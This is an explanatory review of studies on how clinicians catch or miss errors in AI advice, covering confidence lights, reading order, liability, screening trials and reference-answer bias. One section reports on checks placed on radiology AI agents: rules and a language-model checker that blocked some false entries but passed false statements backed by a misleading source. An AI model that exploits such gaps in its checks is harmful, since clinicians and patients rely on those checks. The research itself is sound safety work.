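In June 2026 the group that ran the Pakistani trial of flawed GPT-4o advice reported on a possible remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training judged six written cases and could consult ready-made advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers put clinically significant errors into the advice on three cases and randomly assigned physicians to see the advice alone or with two warnings.

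One warning gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The other showed a rating of the advice on the case at hand, as a number and a coloured light. According to the trial's registration, three language models each generated a confidence rating for the advice, and the average determined the colour. The three were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.1 had also supplied the advice.

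| Light | Average confidence of the three models |
|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's accuracy on the test questions |
| Orange | Above that accuracy but below 100% |
| Green | 100% |

Two confident models can outweigh a third that detects an error. Suppose ChatGPT's accuracy on the test questions is 80%. If two models rate their confidence in a piece of advice at 100% and the third detects an error and rates it at 50%, the average is 83% and the light is orange. The third rating would have to be below 40% to turn the light red. The colour also depends on which test questions the researchers choose. If ChatGPT's accuracy on them were 90%, the original ratings would turn the light red.

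Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the group's earlier trial, flawed advice lowered the average score by 14 points, so the warnings may have recovered about half of that loss. The comparison is rough because the two trials used different models and physicians.

The 7.6 points are an average over all six cases, so they don't separate the warnings' effect when the advice was flawed from their effect when it was sound. If the warnings made no difference when the advice was sound, they raised scores by about 15 points when it was flawed. But they could also have made physicians distrust good advice. If scores fell by four points in the three cases with sound advice, they must have risen by about 19 points in the other three. In a clinic where the model is wrong in one case out of ten, those effects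 would lower the average score by 1.7 points. Green lights could also have raised scores when the advice was sound, by encouraging physicians to use good advice they would otherwise have ignored.

Everyone in the treatment group saw both warnings, so the trial can't show whether the accuracy figure would have worked without the light. A simple warning may help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* describes three experiments in which people classified invented tissue samples with help from a biased AI, and reports that warnings made them less likely to adopt its bias. The researchers invented the task to keep prior knowledge from affecting the results, but a warning in a hospital is meant to make clinicians use what they already know.

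### When the checking models share the error

A light based on other models' answers works only if those models detect the mistake, and studies outside medicine suggest that they often won't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. This was more common among models from the same company and among more accurate models. As models improve, they will make fewer errors, but other models may be more likely to share the ones that remain.

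Using checkers from different companies may not solve this. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that the two different models with the most similar errors were one from Google and one from Alibaba. Their errors were more alike than those of two Alibaba models of different sizes.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The vote suffered because models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the others outvoted it too often.

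Averaging three models' confidence ratings has the same weakness. If all three make the same error, the light can turn green on wrong advice. That would probably reassure a physician more than having no light.

The trial was an easy test in this respect because the researchers had planted the errors in GPT-5.1's advice, so the model was not especially likely to judge them correct. When GPT-5.1 makes its own mistake, it may well approve the same reasoning when it checks the advice, and the other models may too. The warnings would then help less in everyday use than they did in the trial.

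### Reading the case before seeing the AI's answer

Clinicians who judge a case before seeing the AI's answer have something to compare it with, and the AI can't influence where they look first. The FDA required this order for CAD. Conti and colleagues report that readers in MASAI, a randomised trial of AI-supported breast screening, also read each mammogram before seeing the AI's marks. But MASAI compared AI-supported screening with ordinary screening, so it doesn't show whether the order mattered.

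*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, while the other eight recorded their own answers first and could revise them after seeing the AI's. The table covers the findings on which radiologists usually agree, where the reference answers are most reliable.

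| | AI's answer shown from the start | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| False positives when the AI was wrong | 41% | 36% |
| False negatives when the AI was wrong | 27% | 25% |

Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer did slightly better when the AI was wrong and slightly worse when it was right. With so few participants, the four-point advantage could easily be due to chance. If the figures are accurate, answering first improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. Below that rate, it causes more errors than it prevents. A hospital might still prefer it if the errors it prevented were more dangerous, but in this experiment, seeing the AI first mostly influenced findings that didn't need urgent care.

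The radiologists who answered first rarely changed their minds, revising 70 of 10,560 answers and about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's. Committing to an answer seems to have protected them by making them stick to it, whether it was right or wrong. They also found the AI less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. The two groups' median times per X-ray were 139 and 152 seconds, so answering first didn't take noticeably longer.

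Results from human medicine are no clearer. In the Milan mammography experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, a wrong AI category shown without a heatmap misled radiologists in about a third of decisions, whether they saw it before or after their first reading. However, the researchers counted different errors in the two orders. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, average scores were 85% when the model went first and 82% when the physician did, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers planted no errors in that trial, so it provides little evidence about how well physicians catch them.

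Order may matter more when software suggests a diagnosis than when it marks suspicious spots. *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis* notes that earlier studies of software that marks spots found similar results in both orders, whereas its own results with software that suggests a diagnosis differed more. A reader looking for spots can add the software's finds to their own in either order, but a clinician making a diagnosis has to choose between their own answer and the software's.

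Readers don't always defer to an AI when they see its opinion first. Some screening programmes have two people read each mammogram, and *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested AI as the first reader. The second reader's odds of overturning a wrong opinion were about twice as high when the opinion came from the AI as when it came from a radiologist. Even so, final decisions were less accurate when the AI read first, before adjustment for the first reader's accuracy. The study had only four second readers, all radiologists.

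### How jurors judge the two orders

Reading first may also change who is blamed for a mistake. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested this in an experiment that *Nature Health* published in March 2026. Their preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, describes how 282 people read about an invented lawsuit in which an AI correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered permanent brain damage.

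Of the 142 participants who read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 (74.7%) sided with the patient. Of the 140 who read that the radiologist had looked twice, first without the AI and then with it, 74 (52.9%) did. The difference is about 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 11 to 33).

Although the AI was right in this case, the experiment is relevant to catching errors because fear of blame can push radiologists to agree with an AI that is wrong. Baird makes this argument in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, and adds that patients get unnecessary scans and tests as a result. In the group's earlier work, jurors were more lenient towards radiologists who had agreed with the AI, and telling jurors how often the AI was wrong reduced the blame for disagreeing. A radiologist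 who expects jurors to respect an independent first reading may find it easier to overrule a wrong suggestion, though nobody in the experiment had to make that decision.

Jurors may also have rewarded the radiologist's extra effort rather than the order of the steps. The researchers could test this by describing a radiologist who looked at the images twice, both times after seeing the AI's result. The jurors judged a short written story, without the expert witnesses and group discussion of a real trial.

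Bernstein said in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that reading twice takes longer and that each practice must weigh the time against the legal protection. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports that his group presumes reading twice also makes radiologists more accurate, but calls this benefit theoretical.

### Checking drafts before a clinician sees them

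Software could remove some errors before a clinician has to find them. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six AI agents, language models that can open records and save entries themselves. The agents did fictional radiology paperwork tasks, such as recording whether anyone had told the treating doctor about an urgent finding. In 43 of the 91 task versions, one document contained a plausible but misleading statement.

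Each agent did every task under three levels of checking, for a total of 1,638 runs. The researchers counted an error as serious if it could have had immediate consequences for the patient's care.

| Checks before an entry was saved | Runs with a serious error |
|---|---|
| Basic system permissions | 19.4% |
| Permissions and 11 fixed rules | 16.7% |
| Permissions, rules and a language-model checker | 13.2% |

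The rules and the checker together cut serious errors by about a third. The drop from the rules alone could be due to chance.

The rules checked details that software can verify without understanding the medicine: whether a cited report existed, whether it was the current version and whether the record supported a claim that someone had passed on a finding. One agent was summarising a CT scan that showed an unexpected blood clot in the lung. It added that a finding had been "communicated in person", but that finding came from the previous day's chest X-ray. A reader could have thought the treating doctor already knew about the CT results. A rule blocked the entry because the cited report belonged to a different examination.

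The language-model checker compared the meaning of each entry with the sources. It looked for "possible" findings stated as definite, old findings presented as new, contradictions and important omissions.

Both kinds of check could pass a false statement that had a genuine source. In one task, a letter from another hospital named the wrong side for a collapsed lung. A rule can confirm that the letter exists and belongs to the patient, but it can't detect that the writer confused left and right. With both kinds of check in place, 17.4% of the tasks with misleading documents still ended in a serious error. Across all three levels of checking, 58% of the erroneous written statements in these tasks cited the misleading document, so a clinician who only checked that a statement had a source would have missed them too.

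When Eminovic and colleagues replaced the small checking model with the more capable Claude Sonnet 5.5 for two of the agents, serious errors didn't fall any further.

The checks also blocked many correct entries. With both in place, 404 of 595 blocks (68%) were unnecessary. The agents could revise a blocked entry and try again, so these blocks didn't noticeably reduce how many tasks they completed correctly. But if a hospital showed the same alerts to doctors, about two out of three would be false alarms, and doctors might learn to dismiss them, as radiologists did with CAD marks.

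No clinicians took part, so the study doesn't show how many errors would have reached patients. If clinicians missed two thirds of the remaining errors, as in the simulation of drafted replies by Biro and colleagues, serious errors would get through in about 9% of drafts, compared with 13% without the checks. Clinicians would probably miss a somewhat larger share, since the errors that pass the checks tend to be the plausible ones, and cleaner drafts might also make clinicians less careful. But their miss rate would have to rise to 98% to cancel the benefit.

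### Training on known failures

Many researchers recommend teaching clinicians how AI fails. Conti and colleagues propose targeted training for breast radiologists. AuntMinnie reports that an editorial on the Nottingham mammography study calls for particular care with residents and young radiologists. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, suggests that clinicians practise on simulated patients while receiving deliberately wrong AI advice. None of these recommendations comes with a test of whether trained clinicians miss fewer errors.

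*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) offers the most detailed plan. A hospital would occasionally put a small but important mistake into an AI-drafted email to a patient. If the doctor tried to send it, the system would flag the attempt, and someone would immediately explain what the doctor had missed. Doctors rarely get such prompt feedback in ordinary work. If many doctors missed the mistakes, the hospital could arrange a course.

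Drills could also make doctors too suspicious, so the proposal includes a debriefing that tells them neither to ignore the AI nor to trust it blindly. To test whether drills work, researchers could randomly assign doctors to have them or not, then plant errors in drafts some months later. These errors would need to differ from those in the drills, because a doctor who has learned to look for a missing allergy may still overlook a wrong dose. The researchers would also need to count both the errors doctors missed and the sound drafts they needlessly rewrote.

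### Fewer missed cancers, more false alarms

Most imaging AI gives each scan or spot a score, and a threshold determines which scores count as suspicious. The Nottingham researchers recommended that companies choose a threshold that leaves fewer cancers unmarked, though this would also cause more false alarms.

Imaging Technology News' *AI Helps Achieve Higher Negative Predictive Value, Recall Rates* (2025) reports the effect of lowering the threshold for an AI reading breast scans by itself. Counting intermediate-risk scans as suspicious, along with high-risk ones, raised sensitivity from 74.4% to 94.0%, but it also raised the share of women flagged from 14.0% to 41.8%. If six in 1,000 women have cancer, the lower threshold would flag 278 more women per 1,000, about one of whom would have cancer.

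The threshold matters even more if the AI decides which scans a radiologist reads, because radiologists can't catch errors on scans they never open. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, using 114,229 past mammograms and an AI model called Mirai.

| Highest score that the AI rules out | Mammograms left unread | Cancers among them | Of these, cancers that radiologists had caught |
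|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 85,220 (75%) | 223 | 141 |
| 0.05 | 41,127 (36%) | 49 | 30 |

The lower threshold would save less than half as much reading as the higher one, but would lose only about a fifth as many of the cancers that radiologists had caught. Bernstein and colleagues add that radiologists might do better with fewer scans to read. At the lower threshold, the remaining scans include 129 cancers that radiologists had originally missed. If radiologists now found 30% of those, or about 39, they would find more cancers than the 30 lost. The researchers assumed the 30% for illustration.

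These calculations describe the AI's errors, not how clinicians respond to them. A direct test would have the same radiologists use the same tool at two thresholds. A lower threshold marks more cancers but also adds false marks, and without such a test, it's unclear whether radiologists would find the extra cancers or dismiss those marks along with the false ones.

Hospitals may be able to reduce false alarms by adjusting the AI's threshold to their equipment. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, the AI flagged nearly a third fewer scans and performed better overall at screening when each of three mammography machines had its own threshold. Even then, it would have sent at least twice as many cases to the radiologists' joint review meetings as the existing screening programme did.

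## Do the laboratory miss rates hold in ordinary practice?

Most of the miss rates so far come from experiments, and clinics differ from experiments in ways that could raise or lower them. The number of errors that get through also depends on how often the AI is wrong, which researchers usually choose themselves in an experiment.

### Why experiments may exaggerate the problem

Researchers include many wrong suggestions because they would otherwise need hundreds of participants. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions in their main set wrong, and the commercial tool had misread 28 of the 60 mammograms in the Nottingham experiment (47%). Other experiments used a smaller share of wrong suggestions; Bernstein and colleagues made 12 of 90 results wrong (13%). Sánchez concludes that Dratsch and colleagues showed that wrong advice can sway radiologists, but not how large the effect is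 in routine screening.

Disease is also far more common in test sets than among a clinic's patients. AuntMinnieEurope reports that half of the mammograms in the Milan experiment and two-thirds of those in Nottingham showed cancer. In the screening studies covered by the systematic review *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, only 0.64% to 1.22% of women had cancer.

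Planted errors can also fall on unusually easy cases. The radiologists in Bernstein's study found nearly all of the four mislabelled cancers when they worked alone. Real software tends to miss cancers that radiologists also find hard to see, as CAD did, so they would have overlooked some of these anyway. Planting errors on easily visible cancers therefore exaggerates the harm.

Participants may also trust a sham system more than a real one. Dratsch and colleagues first showed their participants ten correct suggestions, whereas a radiologist who has used a tool for a year may know where it fails. And because no patient is at risk, participants may check less carefully than at work.

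### Why experiments may understate it

On the other hand, participants know that someone will score their answers, which may make them more careful. They also encounter errors often enough to stay alert.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, compared miss rates for the same mammograms in ordinary practice and in a study session. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital, which raised the share with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%). Six of them later read all 100 cases in a session they knew was a study, and missed an average of 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in practice.

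Evans and colleagues changed both the setting and the frequency of cancer, so they couldn't separate the effects of the two. Their result is still a reason to doubt that people are more careful when a patient is at risk, but they didn't vary how often software was wrong.

Few researchers have varied the AI's error rate, and one detailed study that did so tested online workers, not clinicians. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) asked the workers to look for a letter T among similar shapes. A simulated AI drew a box around each T it supposedly found, and the researchers set its accuracy between 50% and 95%.

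In the first experiment with the AI, about 200 workers rejected 97% of false boxes when the AI was right 80% of the time and 89% when it was right 90% of the time. The decline from the least accurate AI to the most accurate was statistically significant. Ts that the AI had missed were hard to find at every error rate, and workers' success at finding them declined little or not at all. Later experiments had mixed results, and in one, workers rejected more false boxes at 90% accuracy than at 80%. Each worker with the most accurate AI also saw only two errors of each kind, so the experiments are weak evidence that rare errors are harder to catch.

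In a similar test described in RSNA's *High Accuracy AI Improves Lung Cancer Detection* (2023), 30 radiologists and residents read 120 chest X-rays alone and then again with one of two AI systems, without knowing that the systems differed. Readers with the more accurate AI found 63% of the tumours, up from 53% without it, while those with the less accurate AI didn't improve. Readers with the more accurate AI also changed their answers more often (67%, compared with 59%), according to AuntMinnie's *AI improves lung cancer detection on chest radiographs*. If people trust a better AI more, they may miss a larger share of its remaining errors, but a better AI also makes more suggestions worth following, and these figures don't separate the right suggestions from the wrong ones.

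Most experiments therefore exaggerate how often clinicians receive wrong suggestions, but their miss rates could be too high or too low.

### How a tool can mislead people and still help

Let p be the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, g the accuracy that clinicians gain when it is right, and h the accuracy they lose when it is wrong. Then

net effect = (1 − p) × g − p × h

The tool makes no difference overall when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

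p = g ÷ (g + h)

This is the break-even point. In the invented example from the start, where g was 5 percentage points and h was 30, it was about 14%. If that tool is wrong in 30% of cases, as in several experiments, accuracy falls by 5.5 points. If it is wrong in 2%, accuracy rises by 4.3 points, even though each wrong suggestion misleads clinicians just as easily.

The 14% depends entirely on the invented values. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, right answers from the language model raised physicians' accuracy by about 17 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 18, so the break-even point is about 49%. But the model was wrong in only 12.5% of decisions. The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues gives a break-even point of about 59% for dangerous prescriptions, because correct alerts helped so much.

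Evidence from outside medicine also varies. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) cites a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, which found that automated aids tend to stop helping when they are right less than about 70% of the time. The AI in the 2023 study was right 70% of the time and still helped.

Matzen and colleagues report a benefit even from an AI that was right only half the time. Workers who had this AI were 87% accurate, compared with 80% for a group without AI. But the researchers required only the first group to have a record of high-quality work, which could explain some or all of the difference.

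Clinicians can also lose the benefit of AI by ignoring good advice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and didn't improve on average when they had them. If g fell to one point while h stayed at 30, the break-even point would be about 3%. But people who ignore good advice probably ignore some bad advice too, which would also reduce h.

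### What the calculation leaves out

The formula's biggest omission is severity. It treats every error as equally bad, but a missed cancer usually matters more than an unnecessary scan. If each error the AI causes did ten times as much harm as each error it prevents, the break-even point in the invented example would fall from 14% to 5 ÷ (5 + 300), or about 1.6%. The errors AI causes can also be less harmful than those it prevents. In the paediatric discharge trial, the researchers rated none of the missed errors as serious.

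An overall error rate is particularly misleading when disease is rare. Software that called every mammogram normal would be wrong for only about 1% of women, but it would miss every cancer. For screening, it makes more sense to calculate the error rate separately for women with cancer.

In the Nottingham experiment, readers' sensitivity fell by 32 points on the 14 cancers the tool missed. To make up for this, they would have had to gain about 17 points on the other 26. If the tool had missed only one cancer in ten, a gain of 3.6 points on the others would have been enough.

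In *AI-supported approaches for mammography single and double reading*, Brancato, Magni and colleagues (2025) found a clear overall benefit with a tool from the same company. Their 26 radiologists read 150 mammograms, 30 of which showed cancer. Average sensitivity rose from 69.2% without AI to 84.5% with it, while specificity hardly changed (91.8% and 90.8%).

A tool can also have a low average error rate but often be wrong for some groups of patients. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, gives Knowable Magazine the example of a tool that is wrong on 30% of scans if the patient moved. Such a tool could help overall and still do harm in those cases.

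### What happened in the Swedish screening trial

MASAI, the randomised Swedish trial, tested the overall effect of AI support in real patients. It assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The AI sorted mammograms to be read by one or two radiologists and helped the radiologists detect cancers.

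The final results appeared in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues counted interval cancers, cancers that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The table also includes the detection rates that Sánchez reports.

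| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

If wrong suggestions had caused many more missed cancers than the AI helped to find, interval cancers should have increased. The trial ruled out an increase of more than 20%, which was its aim. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) describes this as a 12% reduction, but the difference could be due to chance. AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

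The rise in sensitivity is harder to interpret. The rates imply that AI-supported screening found about 75 more cancers than standard screening but had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed during the follow-up. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that MASAI didn't measure overdiagnosis, the detection of such harmless cancers, or deaths from breast cancer.

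These totals don't show how often a wrong suggestion misled a radiologist. A gain of 75 cancers could mean that the AI helped radiologists find 75 and misled nobody, or that it helped them find 95 and led them to miss 20. Interval cancers don't show how often this happened either, because they include tumours that grew after the screening. Even when a radiologist overlooked a cancer, the reason could have been the AI's failure to mark it or the lack of a second reader.

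### Counting individual alerts in Germany

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers about 462,000 women in Germany. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. These rates are statistically adjusted because radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the AI.

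When a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the software showed an alert prompting the radiologist to reconsider.

| What happened after an alert | Number |
|---|---|
| The radiologist saw the alert | 2,233 |
| The radiologist accepted it | 1,077 |
| The woman returned for more tests | 541 |
| The tests found cancer | 204 |

Radiologists therefore accepted 873 alerts that didn't lead to a cancer diagnosis. In 536 of the 1,077 accepted cases, the woman was never called back. In Germany, several radiologists discuss each suspicious mammogram before deciding whether to call the woman back, and this presumably stopped many of the false alarms. Experiments with individual readers usually don't include these discussions.

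Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues don't yet know how many of those rejections left a cancer undetected, but they plan to examine this in two to three years of follow-up.

The AI also tagged more than half of all mammograms as normal. Radiologists found cancer in 20 of 154,891 tagged mammograms (about 1.3 per 10,000) when they used the AI and in 25 of 107,164 (about 2.3 per 10,000) when they didn't. This could mean the tag made them less careful. They did read tagged mammograms faster, in a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 for those with neither a tag nor an alert.

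But radiologists could already see the tag in the list of cases when they chose whether to use the AI. If they opened the more doubtful cases without the AI, that alone would have led them to find more cancers in those cases. The figures also leave out cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

The results may not apply to tools that mark suspicious areas from the start. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) found that people missed fewer rare targets when they searched an image before seeing the software's marks.

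Hospitals can estimate a minimum miss rate from their own records. Kottler says she would talk to a radiologist who accepted 99 out of 100 results from an AI that was 95% accurate. About five of the 100 results would be wrong. The radiologist rejected only one result, so they must have accepted at least four of the five errors, or 80%. A hospital can do this calculation only if it has reliable reference answers to show how often the AI is wrong.

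### When the reference answer is wrong

Researchers identify misses by comparing clinicians' answers with a reference answer. Suppose experts prepare the reference with help from an AI and accept its mistake when it overlooks a fracture. The researchers will then mark a clinician who notices the fracture as wrong, and they won't count a miss when a clinician follows the same AI.

Screening data can hide misses in a similar way. A woman usually has a biopsy only if someone finds her mammogram suspicious, so if both the AI and the radiologist overlook a cancer, she is recorded as healthy. In the systematic review of AI errors, two of the six studies that reported error rates counted only cancers found at screening. The other four also counted cancers diagnosed between screenings (interval cancers), which include some that both the AI and the radiologist missed.

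Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély tested how much the reference answer can change the results in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (November 2026). Their participants, 51 Hungarian high-school students rather than clinicians, looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart and in random order.

The researchers first scored the students against the labels in a public collection of X-rays. Nobody had used AI to prepare these labels, but the researchers had trained the AI on other labels from the same collection. They then scored the students against the judgement of a radiologist and two residents, who saw neither the labels nor the AI's answers. This panel considered 23 of the 50 images too uncertain to classify.

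| Reference answer | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Public labels, 50 images | 60.4% | 65.3% |
| Expert panel, 27 clear images | 78.4% | 80.8% |

The gain was statistically significant when answers were scored against the public labels, but not in the main analysis, which used the panel's answers. Most of the difference between the two results came from leaving out the uncertain images, where the AI had moved students towards the public label. On the 27 clear images, the gain wasn't significant with the public labels either.

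The researchers were worried about hidden misses, in which the AI and the public label both called a knee healthy but the panel found arthritis. Only two images showed this. The 51 decisions in which students agreed with the AI on these images counted as correct under the public labels but as overreliance under the panel's answers.

A faulty reference can exaggerate misses as well as hide them. Three other images were publicly labelled healthy, but the AI and the panel found arthritis. By the panel's diagnosis, 101 decisions that had counted as overreliance were correct, so overreliance across the 27 clear images fell from 11.4% of decisions to 7.8%.

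Baltay and colleagues found no sign that the AI and the public labels shared a tendency to miss arthritis. The panel's answer is also not necessarily right, because its three members often disagreed about the exact grade before discussing the images.

Adding more reviewers doesn't always make the reference more reliable. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people labelling data missed positive cases more often when these were rare. In one experiment where 10% of cases were positive, individuals missed more than half of them, and combining more people's judgements didn't reduce the misses. A biopsy or several years of follow-up gives a more independent answer, though the AI may still influence who gets the biopsy.
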